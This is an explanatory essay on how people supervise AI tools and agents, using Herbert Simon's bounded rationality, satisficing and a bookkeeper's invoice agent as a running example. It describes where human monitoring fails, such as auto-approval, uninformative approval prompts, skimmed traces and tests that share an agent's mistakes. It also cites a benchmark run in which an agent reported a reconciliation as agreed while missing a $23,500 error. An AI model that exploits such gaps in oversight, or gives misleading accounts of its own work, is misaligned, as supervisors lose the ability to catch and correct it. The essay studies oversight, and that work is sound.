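# Bounded rationality and the difficulty of monitoring and adjusting complex AI systems

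## What supervising an AI system involves

Supervising an AI system means finding out how well it performs and changing it when it performs badly. Many people do this without thinking of it as a job, including radiologists who read scans with a detection program, lecturers who check marks a model has given, and programmers who hand tasks to a coding tool. Vendors tell them to check the output, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems, interpret their outputs and override them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that almost all the responsibility for supervision falls on users, while the products mostly lack the means to do it.

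A supervisor is anyone who uses an AI system and has to notice and correct its mistakes, whatever their job title. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can fill several roles, as when a radiologist works with a diagnostic tool, overrules it on a particular scan and reports a pattern of errors to its developers. Monitoring is finding out how well the system is performing, during its work or afterwards. Adjusting is changing its instructions, settings, permissions, examples or model so that it performs better. A radiologist who amends one wrong report protects that patient but has not adjusted the system, which may well make the same mistake again.

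Monitoring and adjusting machines are both older than AI. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervisor of an autopilot or an industrial robot as someone who plans the work, teaches the machine by giving it instructions, monitors it, intervenes when it strays, and learns from the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) explains that these stages form loops, since an intervention can send the supervisor back to teaching and the lessons of one job inform the plan for the next. Monitoring and adjusting therefore depend on each other, because a supervisor has to notice a mistake before having a reason to change anything, and then has to check whether the change helped.

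### Three kinds of system

How much a supervisor has to monitor depends on what the AI system produces. The simplest case is a single prediction. For example, a program examines a CT scan of the head and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist looks at the same scan and agrees or disagrees. Checking even simple outputs can be a lot of work when there are many of them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check a model's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each. This left less than 15 seconds per answer for anyone who tried to read them all. Participants often tried to do so, and found the method ineffective and frustrating.

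Systems that write open-ended text are harder to supervise. A summary of a contract, for example, has no single correct version to compare it with. Any sentence may be wrong, and the summary may also leave out the one clause that matters. Mitchell and colleagues identify two further difficulties. These systems hallucinate, which means they present inventions as fact, and they have abilities that nobody programmed or foresaw and that work only some of the time. Because these abilities are unreliable, success on a hard request is weak evidence that the system will succeed on an easy one.

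An AI agent plans and carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) stresses that a supervisor has to judge what the agent does as well as what it delivers. An agent can delete a file or send money before anyone checks its work, whereas a bad paragraph does no harm until somebody relies on it.

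The supervisor follows all this mainly through the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons that the product displays. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a trace usually contains the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason given for it, summaries, references, and screenshots if the agent used a browser.

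At some points the agent also stops and displays an approval prompt, which requests the supervisor's permission for one action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts and then surveyed 115. Practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less clear about the agents' decisions, use of data and background activity. Supervisors who don't build software will usually start with less understanding of their agents. Supervisors can also switch the prompts off. The Decoder reports that, in a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent Claude Code, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share grew with experience.

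The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed supervised their agents at four stages, by setting limits before the work began, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. A supervisor can see different things at each stage, so checking at one cannot always replace checking at another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. For example, a user might approve a plan to pay a supplier without seeing that the payment command contains someone else's account number.

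### A bookkeeper and her invoice agent

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm has an AI agent that handles supplier invoices in 40 steps, from reading the invoice to scheduling the payment. This invented example reflects real work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for capturing invoices, validating them against purchase orders, finding duplicates, proposing payments and executing them. Microsoft's accounting software, Business Central, offers a Payables Agent that drafts purchase invoices for a person to approve. The 40 steps might run as follows.

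| Steps | What the agent does | A mistake that can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Opens the email and reads amounts and dates from the invoice | Misreads a digit |
| 6–11 | Finds the supplier in the firm's records and compares bank details | Picks a supplier with a similar name |
| 12–19 | Compares each line with the purchase order and the contract | Accepts a price from an expired contract |
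| 20–27 | Assigns each line to a ledger account and a tax code | Books a new machine as a repair |
| 28–32 | Searches for duplicates | Misses an invoice that came twice under different numbers |
| 33–36 | Writes the draft and requests approval where the rules demand it | Treats an unusual item as routine |
| 37–40 | Chooses a payment date and schedules the payment | Schedules payment before the goods arrive |

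She can see the original invoice, the finished draft, the trace and any approval prompt. In Microsoft's product, a timeline shows the key steps that the agent and people have taken, and a notification appears when the agent needs a decision, such as when it finds no matching supplier. Creating a new supplier or using an unusual account always requires human approval. She cannot see the computation inside the model that led it to choose one ledger account over another. To judge that choice, she has the stated reason, if there is one, and her knowledge of the firm.

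When handling a single invoice, she can overwrite a value, decline a new supplier or stop the task. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* describes controls of this sort. She can also adjust the agent itself by rewriting its instructions, lowering the amount above which it must request approval, adding example invoices, or editing the table that links descriptions to ledger accounts. An edit to that table affects every later invoice with a matching description, including ones she has not thought of.

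She is responsible for more than she has seen. If the firm pays the same bill twice, the owner and the auditor will come to her. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes people who use spreadsheet agents as being in the same position. They must stand behind decisions in their own cells that they neither made nor saw being made.

All of this matters because agents still make mistakes fairly often. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in July 2026 on 160 bookkeeping tasks written by accounting experts, each graded against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The best model met 56.4 percent of the criteria on average. Every model tried each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks fully right on all eight tries. These figures overstate the trouble our bookkeeper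 should expect, because material was deliberately kept for the benchmark when three earlier models had scored low on it, and month-end accounting takes more judgement than a routine invoice. But they show that an agent can get much of a job right and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

One practice run excerpted by Benchek and colleagues is close to her situation in length. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, the agent had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs advanced to clients with its general ledger. In its final message, the agent reported that the balances agreed and proposed one small relabelling, worth $2,950. The real error was $23,500 in fees for contract attorneys, which the firm had booked as an expense instead of an asset. The agent had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document that settled how to treat them. The final message would have looked like a tidy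 reconciliation to a supervisor, who could have caught the error in the full trace only by noticing that this document was missing.

### Four conditions for effective supervision

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor in the bookkeeper's position is effective at reducing the risk if and only if four conditions are all met, so strength in one does not make up for the lack of another.

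*Causal power* is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The bookkeeper has it if she can stop a payment by declining it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which are controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. An approval prompt that reaches her after the payment has gone out would also be a pseudo-option.

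*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the decision situation: what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions are available, and what each would do. Suppose the agent has recorded the purchase of a machine as a repair. The bookkeeper needs to recognise the mistake, know where to correct it, and have some idea of how the correction affects the tax return, but she can be unsure about much else.

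*Self-control* means that the supervisor can choose any available course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to stay focused on the task, so even a sober and rested adult may still lack it. They give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, and they judge such oversight ineffective.

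A supervisor has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. This condition is harder for the bookkeeper to meet because she is both user and supervisor. As a user she wants to finish the month's invoices, and each check she makes as a supervisor delays that.

Limited knowledge threatens epistemic access. Limited attention threatens both epistemic access and self-control, because a person whose mind has drifted neither takes in the trace nor controls their own checking. Causal power and intentions are less exposed but still vulnerable. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder supervisors and mark which conditions each one affects. Time pressure can reduce causal power as well as knowledge, for example when a supervisor has only a moment to override the system. Exhaustion and automation bias both weaken epistemic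 access, self-control and intentions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong; after a long run without bad consequences, people may grow careless and stop trying to check. Sterz and colleagues based these links on reasoning and say that many still need empirical research.

On this account, the definition's requirements of causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also exactly the conditions for moral responsibility. A bookkeeper who had no way of knowing that the agent had skipped a document was therefore not morally responsible for the error, even if her employer holds her to account for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can use supervisors in this way, as scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused. The definition deliberately leaves open how much knowledge is "sufficient", since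 a hospital and a mailroom need different standards. As a result, it cannot be used to determine whether checking one invoice in ten is enough.

### A fixed capacity and a growing system

If the agent handles 60 invoices in a day at 40 steps each, a bookkeeper who spends ten seconds on each of the 2,400 steps would need six hours and forty minutes to read them all. If a new version of the agent takes 80 steps per invoice, reading at the same pace would take her more than thirteen hours, but she has no more time in the day and can't hold any more in mind at once. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *bounded rationality* for reasonable choice under such limits of information, attention, time and computing capacity. Gaube and colleagues count it among the basic constraints on anyone who oversees AI.

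Complex interactions between a system's parts are a greater difficulty than the number of steps. The more parts interact, the harder it is to infer the behaviour of the whole system from them. A bookkeeper who had read all 2,400 steps might still not know what a changed instruction would do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at chosen points in a long chain of actions, because people cannot approve every one, with closer control where an action is risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. This saves attention, but whoever chooses the points must have some idea where the agent tends to fail. People might gain this knowledge through instruction and practice, and training is the only one of Sterz and colleagues' sixteen factors that they connect with all four conditions. If the supervisor's capacity is fixed and the system grows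 more complex, what happens to monitoring and adjusting, and can learning compensate?

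## Bounded rationality as Simon defined it

The bookkeeper cannot read everything her agent does, but she still has to decide what to approve. Herbert Simon, who trained as a political scientist and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, asked what it would mean for someone in that position to choose rationally. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed a model for people with limited knowledge and limited ability to compute. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces the phrase "bounded rationality" to a book Simon published in 1957.

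Economic theory at the time assumed an "economic man" who knew a great deal about his circumstances, had stable preferences, and could calculate which of his options was best. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity that people really have. He treated the limits of the mind as constraints on the problem, as he did facts about the world. A person's computing capacity limits what she can work out in an hour, just as her top speed limits how far she can travel in that time.

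### What the classical rules demand

In Simon's model, *A* is the set of all actions open to the chooser, and *Å* is the part of *A* that she actually considers, which may leave out some good ones. *S* is the set of possible outcomes, and *Sₐ* is the subset that she thinks might follow from action *a*. The pay-off *V(s)* is a number for how much she values outcome *s*. Sometimes she also knows *Pₐ(s)*, the probability that *s* will follow if she chooses *a*.

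Simon used these elements to state three classical rules of choice. Under the max-min rule, the chooser assumes the worst will happen and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which means maximising the minimum of *V(s)* over *Sₐ*. Under the probabilistic rule, she picks the action with the highest expected pay-off, the sum of *V(s)Pₐ(s)* over *Sₐ*. The third rule applies when each action has a single known outcome, and she picks the action whose outcome has the highest pay-off. The first two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one action leads to a pay-off of 10 or 2, and another to 6 or 5. Under max-min, she picks the second action, because its worst pay-off is 5 rather than 2. But if the first action has an 80 percent chance of yielding 10, its expected pay-off is 8.4, more than the second can yield.

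All three rules require the chooser to list every outcome of every action, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. She must also attach a pay-off to each outcome and be able to rank any two of them. For the probabilistic rule, she needs the probabilities as well. Replacing *A* with *Å* shortens the list of actions but leaves the other demands in place. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, in choices of any complexity. His alternative rested on what he called casual empiricism. The 1955 paper therefore offers a model of how people might choose, and Simon left it to others to find out how often they choose that way.

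### Searching for a satisfactory result

Simon's main simplification was to let *V(s)* take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. His example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. An offer of $14,000 has a pay-off of 0, while $16,000 and $25,000 both have a pay-off of 1. The aspiration level is the boundary between unsatisfactory and satisfactory outcomes, here $15,000.

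Simon defended treating offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though any sensible seller prefers the larger one. He argued that buyers often come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will arrive. If several offers come together, she considers the highest. He added that in some choices, improvements beyond a certain point matter so little that treating all good results alike is a fair approximation.

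With a two-valued pay-off, the chooser first looks for a set of outcomes *S′* that are all satisfactory, so that *V(s)* = 1 for every *s* in *S′*. She then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set (*Sₐ* ⊆ *S′*), which guarantees a satisfactory result. There may be several such actions, or none. When she examines actions one after another, she takes the first that passes. Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*.

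Satisficing reduces the information needed to choose. At first, the chooser may have only a vague idea of which actions lead to which outcomes. Finding the best action would require a clearer idea of where every action leads, but a satisficer investigates only the actions that look promising and stops on finding one that is good enough.

Simon tried the method on chess. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player using his method picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, examines the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils the win. With this method, Simon had fewer than 100 lines to examine in each of two middle-game positions. His own analysis of two positions illustrates the method without testing it, and the positions may have been favourable. In a draft of *A Behavioral Model of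 Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) uses the term "combinations" for what seem to be the same positions. In chess, a combination is a forcing sequence that leaves the opponent few sensible replies.

The saving also depends on the player's ability to recognise a won position. If she can identify only a few, she gains little by searching for one. Similarly, a person checking another's work cannot satisfice, however much time she has, if she cannot tell whether a result is satisfactory.

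Many choices involve several standards. Simon set a separate threshold for each, so an outcome *s* is satisfactory only if *Vᵢ(s)* ≥ *kᵢ* for every standard *i*. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first room that meets all four standards, so she doesn't have to weigh distance against breakfast.

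### How the aspiration level moves

The aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options, shifts with experience. Simon proposed, as a "vague principle", that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who gets three offers above $15,000 in the first week will hold out for more, and one who gets no offer above $12,000 for two months will settle for less. Because the level falls, a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory at first will usually find something eventually.

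She can also leave the line in place and enlarge *Å* by looking for actions she had not considered. Simon expected more persistent choosers to do more of this. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with probabilities nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

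A seller who knew enough could calculate the lowest price she should accept each day. In an appendix, Simon shows that this price equals what she can expect to get by waiting and choosing optimally from then on. She can find it by working backwards from the last day. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that she must accept whatever comes on the last day. That final offer will be $15,000 on average, so on the day before she should refuse anything lower. On that day she has an even chance of an offer above $15,000, worth $17,500 on average, and otherwise she waits for the expected $15,000. She can therefore expect 0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250, which is the lowest price she should accept two days before the end.

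Each earlier day requires another calculation of this kind, and every calculation requires the probabilities of all later offers, which real sellers rarely know. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

### The bookkeeper's choice in Simon's symbols

Suppose the invoice agent has drafted a payment of $4,800 and displays an approval prompt. The model applies to the bookkeeper's decision as follows.

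| Symbol | Meaning | For this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Every action open to her | Approve, decline, correct a field, phone the supplier, rewrite the agent's instructions, and many more |
| *Å* | The actions she considers | Approve or decline |
| *S* | Possible outcomes | The firm pays correctly, pays twice, pays the wrong supplier, pays late, or books a machine as a repair |
| *Sₐ* | Outcomes that might follow action *a*, as far as she knows | For "approve", before any check: all of these |
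| *Pₐ(s)* | Their probabilities | She has no reliable figures |
| *V(s)* | Pay-off, 1 or 0 | 1 if the firm pays the right supplier the right amount, once, on time and from the right account; otherwise 0 |
| *S′* | A set of satisfactory outcomes | The firm pays correctly |

She cannot yet approve the invoice, because *Sₐ* for approval contains several outcomes outside *S′*, so she gathers information. If she searches the ledger and finds no earlier payment, she can rule out "pays twice", and comparing the bank details with the firm's records may let her rule out "pays the wrong supplier". These checks change only what she must regard as possible, not the invoice. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes a later passage in which Simon makes the same point about chess. The game is perfectly certain, and the player is uncertain only because she cannot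 compute its structure. Similarly, the invoice either is or is not a duplicate, and the records that would settle this may already be on the bookkeeper's computer.

Taken literally, the rule is too strict for her, because she would have to exclude every bad outcome before approving. A ledger search can miss an invoice that came twice under different numbers. Simon's 1953 draft includes a looser rule that accepts an action if its expected pay-off reaches a set level. With pay-offs of 1 and 0, the expected pay-off is the probability of a satisfactory outcome, so she might approve whenever she is at least 99 percent sure of one. But this rule again requires *Pₐ(s)*, and she doesn't know how often the agent gets such invoices wrong. Finding that out is part of monitoring, so she needs some of the results of supervision before she can supervise by this rule.

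Adjusting the agent is even harder to fit into the model. If she rewrites its instructions, *Sₐ* has to cover every later invoice that the new wording affects, and checking a single draft will not narrow that set much.

### Two blades and a shortage of attention

How well a simple rule works depends on where a person uses it. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1972 comparison by Allen Newell and Simon, in which a theory of thinking must analyze both the task environment and the thinker's limits, just as scissors need two blades to cut. A seller who takes the first acceptable offer does well when buyers are rare and badly when a dozen are waiting, although her mind is the same in both cases. When a supervisor checks badly, the cause may likewise be her abilities, the material she has to check, or a poor fit between them.

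Simon emphasised the amount of information in the environment. His talk in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971), quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), begins with an analogy to rabbits. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce because rabbits eat lettuce. Similarly, a world rich in information is poor in attention because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it.

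Recipients therefore bear most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that his friends calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Likewise, a long trace takes the bookkeeper a lot of time to read, even if the vendor can produce it for almost nothing.

He drew a design principle from this. A new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. An invoice agent that reads a dozen documents and returns one line meets this standard, but one that returns forty lines about a two-page invoice may not. A short message can still leave out the one error that matters, as happened with the law firm's accounts.

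People also protect their attention with simple rules. Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman. Someone who follows this advice has time to find the flaw in an argument that came too fast to answer on the spot.

### Other accounts of limited rationality

Researchers have since used Simon's phrase for several different ideas. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who knew Simon and builds on his work, objects to most of these uses. In *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), he describes himself as a contestant in the dispute rather than an observer.

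Bounded rationality differs from irrationality. A chess player who examines 100 lines out of 10²⁴ is working within her limits and may be doing so sensibly, whereas a player with the same limits who moves without considering any reply is playing badly.

Simon's term is also distinct from the biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky catalogued. They compared people's judgements with the rules of logic, probability and expected utility, and recorded where they differed. In one of their problems, most people thought it more probable that a woman called Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This research counts departures from the classical rules as errors. Simon was interested in situations where nobody can apply those rules, and *Mind, rationality, and cognition* gives this as a reason not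 to treat him as a forerunner of the research on biases. He nevertheless admired the results. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality*, recalls asking him about the use of his term for such work. Simon called that use "rhetoric", but said that Kahneman and Tversky had decisively disproved the economists' model.

Gigerenzer's programme, *ecological rationality*, studies which simple rules succeed in which environments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of a person who recognises only one of two tennis players and predicts that this player will win. The rule is useless to someone who has heard of both players or of neither. Gigerenzer also argues that some apparent biases depend on how experimenters choose their questions. He and his colleagues found that overconfidence disappeared when they drew quiz questions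 at random instead of selecting them.

Gigerenzer is more optimistic about simple rules than Simon was at first, and holds that they can predict better than complicated methods. In his early work, Simon wrote of people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts.

*Resource-rational analysis*, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, keeps the idea of an optimum but includes the cost of thinking. In its simplest form, the best method of deciding is the one with the highest expected pay-off after subtracting the cost of the time and effort it takes. For example, if a ten-minute check costs $6 of the bookkeeper's time and prevents an expected loss of $8, it is worth making. If a second ten minutes would prevent only another $2 of expected losses, she should stop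 after the first. The economist George Stigler argued similarly in 1961 that buyers of goods such as used cars search until further searching would cost more than it is likely to gain them.

Simon's central objection to such calculations, already in 1955, was that people making choices do not in general know these costs. A defender of resource-rational analysis can reply that they don't have to, because a researcher can calculate the optimum from outside and then judge how close people's habits come to it. This is a good reply when the aim is to evaluate a checking routine and somebody has measured the costs and losses. It doesn't help a bookkeeper without these figures who has to decide now whether to open one more document.

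### Deciding how much to think

If thinking takes time and effort, it seems that a rational person should decide how much of it to do, but that decision takes thought as well. Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with someone deciding how much to save for retirement (D₀). Before solving that problem, she has to choose a way of deliberating about savings (D₁), but first she has to decide how to make that choice (D₂). If every decision requires an earlier decision about how to make it, she can never begin.

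Some theorists have tried to show mathematically that the series of problems converges to a limit, and that a rational person does whatever is best at that limit. The limit typically lies beyond infinitely many steps, so it has little to do with the problems that people with limited minds face. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed instead that at some level one should stop deliberating and act, by satisficing. Thorstad objects that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it, and an order in which to search, and that people can and often do deliberate about all of these.

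The regress arises only if they must deliberate about these things, and the fact that they can does not show that they must. Simon's house-seller lowers her price after a bad month without first choosing a policy for lowering prices. Her chain of decisions ends in a habit she learned from experience. Simon also pointed out that a satisficer need not estimate the cost of further information.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. How much to save and how to deliberate about it are separate problems with separate answers. People face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberate at the higher ones. He finds it plausible that people regulate their thinking largely by feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that something is not right.

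These replies answer the objection that a limited person could never rationally begin, but they do not show that she will stop at a good point. A habit or a feeling of confidence is only as reliable as the experience it comes from, so a supervisor who has rarely found out when she was wrong may feel confident far too early.

### Whether "good enough" excuses any choice

A person who sets her own standard can apparently justify any choice by setting it low. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a buyer who takes the first car on the lot. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a woman who sells her house for a price she considers good enough, though she could have gotten more without added delay or uncertainty. Slote thought this could be reasonable. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity.

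Simon's argument does not support Slote's seller. He argued for accepting a satisfactory offer because it is hard to know whether a better one will come, and she has no such difficulty. The car buyer is a harder case, because searching further would take him more time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that working out where to set the standard may be as difficult as finding the best car. Simon would answer that the standard adjusts with experience. This works for people who make the same kind of choice repeatedly and see the results. A first-time buyer has no such history, and neither does a supervisor who never learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

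Judging the method and the choice separately also helps. Thorstad's traveller might pass over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles from the conference, and book a mediocre one near the top of her price range. Her method was sensible, since comparing every hotel in town would have taken all evening, but she still got the worse room. Simon wrote in 1976 that behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", and many of his followers conclude that the booking is therefore rational. Thorstad rejects this inference, and points out that people who learn of such a mistake usually want to correct it rather than defend it.

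The same holds for a bookkeeper who follows a reasonable routine and approves a duplicate payment. She still has to recover the money, even though the routine may have been right. In Simon's model, the pay-off also belongs to the person choosing. The house-seller may settle for $15,000 because she bears the loss if that is too little. But the bookkeeper checks payments for her firm, so a routine is good enough only if it meets the firm's standard as well as hers.

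## Good-enough checking and lapses of attention

A bookkeeper may approve a duplicate payment because she decided that an invoice of that size did not justify searching the ledger, which may have been a good decision. Or she may have searched the ledger for an earlier payment and missed it because her attention lapsed. The firm loses the same amount of money in both cases, and its records show the same approval.

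The distinction matters for improving her checking. If she chose to skip the search, she will probably search next time if the amount is larger or she hears that the agent has become less reliable. If she searched and missed the payment, she already wanted to find it, so a reminder that searching is important may not help much.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the bookkeeper expects to lose *q* × *L*. With one, she pays *c* and still expects to lose *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the check misses some errors. Checking therefore pays when

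*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The rule ignores the time she spends correcting an error and the time she wastes on false alarms. Both would make checking somewhat less attractive.

Suppose the agent gets one invoice in a thousand wrong and a check takes the bookkeeper one minute. If the check finds 80 percent of errors, it is worth making only when the loss from an error exceeds 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 1,250 minutes of her time, or almost 21 hours. At $6 for ten minutes, that is $750. If the check finds only 13.6 percent of errors, a figure from an experiment with software testers described below, the break-even loss rises to about 7,350 minutes, or roughly $4,400. An invoice on which the firm could lose $2,000 is therefore worth checking if the bookkeeper is attentive, but not if she is inattentive.

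So poor checking can be a reason to check less or to check better. If she could find 80 percent of errors by spending three minutes on each invoice instead of one, the break-even loss would be 3,750 minutes, about half the figure for a one-minute glance that finds 13.6 percent. She might do best to check fewer invoices and spend more time on each.

A supervisor whose time is fixed has to be stricter than the rule suggests, because checking one invoice leaves less time for the others. She should start with the checks that prevent the most expected loss per minute and stop when her time runs out. If the time per item keeps shrinking, even experts do worse work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

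The rule also treats each check as a separate decision, whereas an agent's early mistake can spoil every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when an agent should stop for confirmation, weighing the time checks take against the time lost redoing work when people find an error late. They then had 48 participants monitor agents and repair their mistakes, sometimes checking only at the end and sometimes also at points selected by the model. The intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. In an earlier round with eight people, however, one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

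### Why supervisors rarely know *q*, *d* or *L*

Supervisors learn about an agent's errors mostly by finding them, and Naito points out that an institution's feedback responds only to the errors it detects. Suppose the bookkeeper has checked 10,000 invoices and found eight errors. Her records would look the same whether the agent made ten errors and she caught 80 percent of them, or it made 59 and she caught 13.6 percent.

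She can still use the rule to judge her present way of checking. It requires only the product of *q* and *d*, which she can estimate from her eight finds in 10,000 checks. But she can't tell whether more careful checking would help. Perfect checking would have found two more errors if the agent made ten, and 51 more if it made 59.

Even estimating the product takes a long time. At 60 invoices a day, 10,000 checks take about eight months of working days, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. If eight checks in 10,000 turn up an error on average, she has a 45 percent chance of finding nothing in her first 1,000. She might then conclude that the agent doesn't make mistakes and stop checking, which would leave her little chance of discovering that she was wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' misperceptions of an AI system's capability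 change the effort they make, and so whether a better system improves the joint result.

People are also poor judges of *d*, their own ability to catch errors. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, in large part because they overrated the precision of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A supervisor who behaved this way would check too little and still trust her own judgement too much.

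Software practitioners may similarly overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0 percent of respondents believed they fully understood how their agents behaved. In the interviews before the survey, where practitioners had to explain their understanding aloud, almost half described it as partial or absent. The interviews and survey involved different people, so overconfidence may not explain the whole gap.

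The loss *L* is often hidden because an approval prompt usually shows a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the file contains. A bookkeeper faces milder versions of this problem. She may not know whether a supplier would return a duplicate payment, or what a wrong tax code will cost when the auditor finds it.

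### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they worked with agents, without defining oversight for them. The developers put very different amounts of work into the four stages of supervision, from setting limits to reviewing the result. Most never read the agent's reasoning while the agent was running. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and relied mainly on reviewing the result afterwards. To make that review manageable, they took four shortcuts.

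Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan. A developer who has spent half an hour agreeing a plan with an agent can check the plan much faster than the code, and one said he didn't care what the agent did in between. Checking the plan instead of the code greatly lowers *c*, but it also makes *d* close to zero for any error the agent makes while carrying out a good plan.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are easy to run and repeat, but their *d* depends on what they cover. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people reviewed the tests and could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That guarantee is hard to give, and an agent that misunderstood the task could write the same misunderstanding into both the code and its tests.

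Developers also skimmed function names, summaries of changes, and stated reasons for anything odd. One compared the agent's work with the reasons it gave and was satisfied when they matched. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function but is much less likely to reveal a missing step, such as the bookkeeping agent's failure to open a document when working on the law firm's accounts.

Finally, developers trusted agents more in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of the agent's code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He had put in the full effort of a review without knowing whether he could recognise an error. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is good evidence only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

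Dhanorkar and colleagues explain the shortcuts by bounded rationality, arguing that developers satisfice, or aim for good-enough supervision, because agents produce more than anyone can examine fully. They consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The first three fit this account well, since each saves a lot of reading and finds at least some errors. The fourth is harder to defend. By the checking rule, a developer who can't recognise errors has little reason to check, but that does not make the work safe to accept. She might ask someone who knows the language, or keep the agent out of that area.

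These interviews show how developers check, but not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review, and most worked at firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered.

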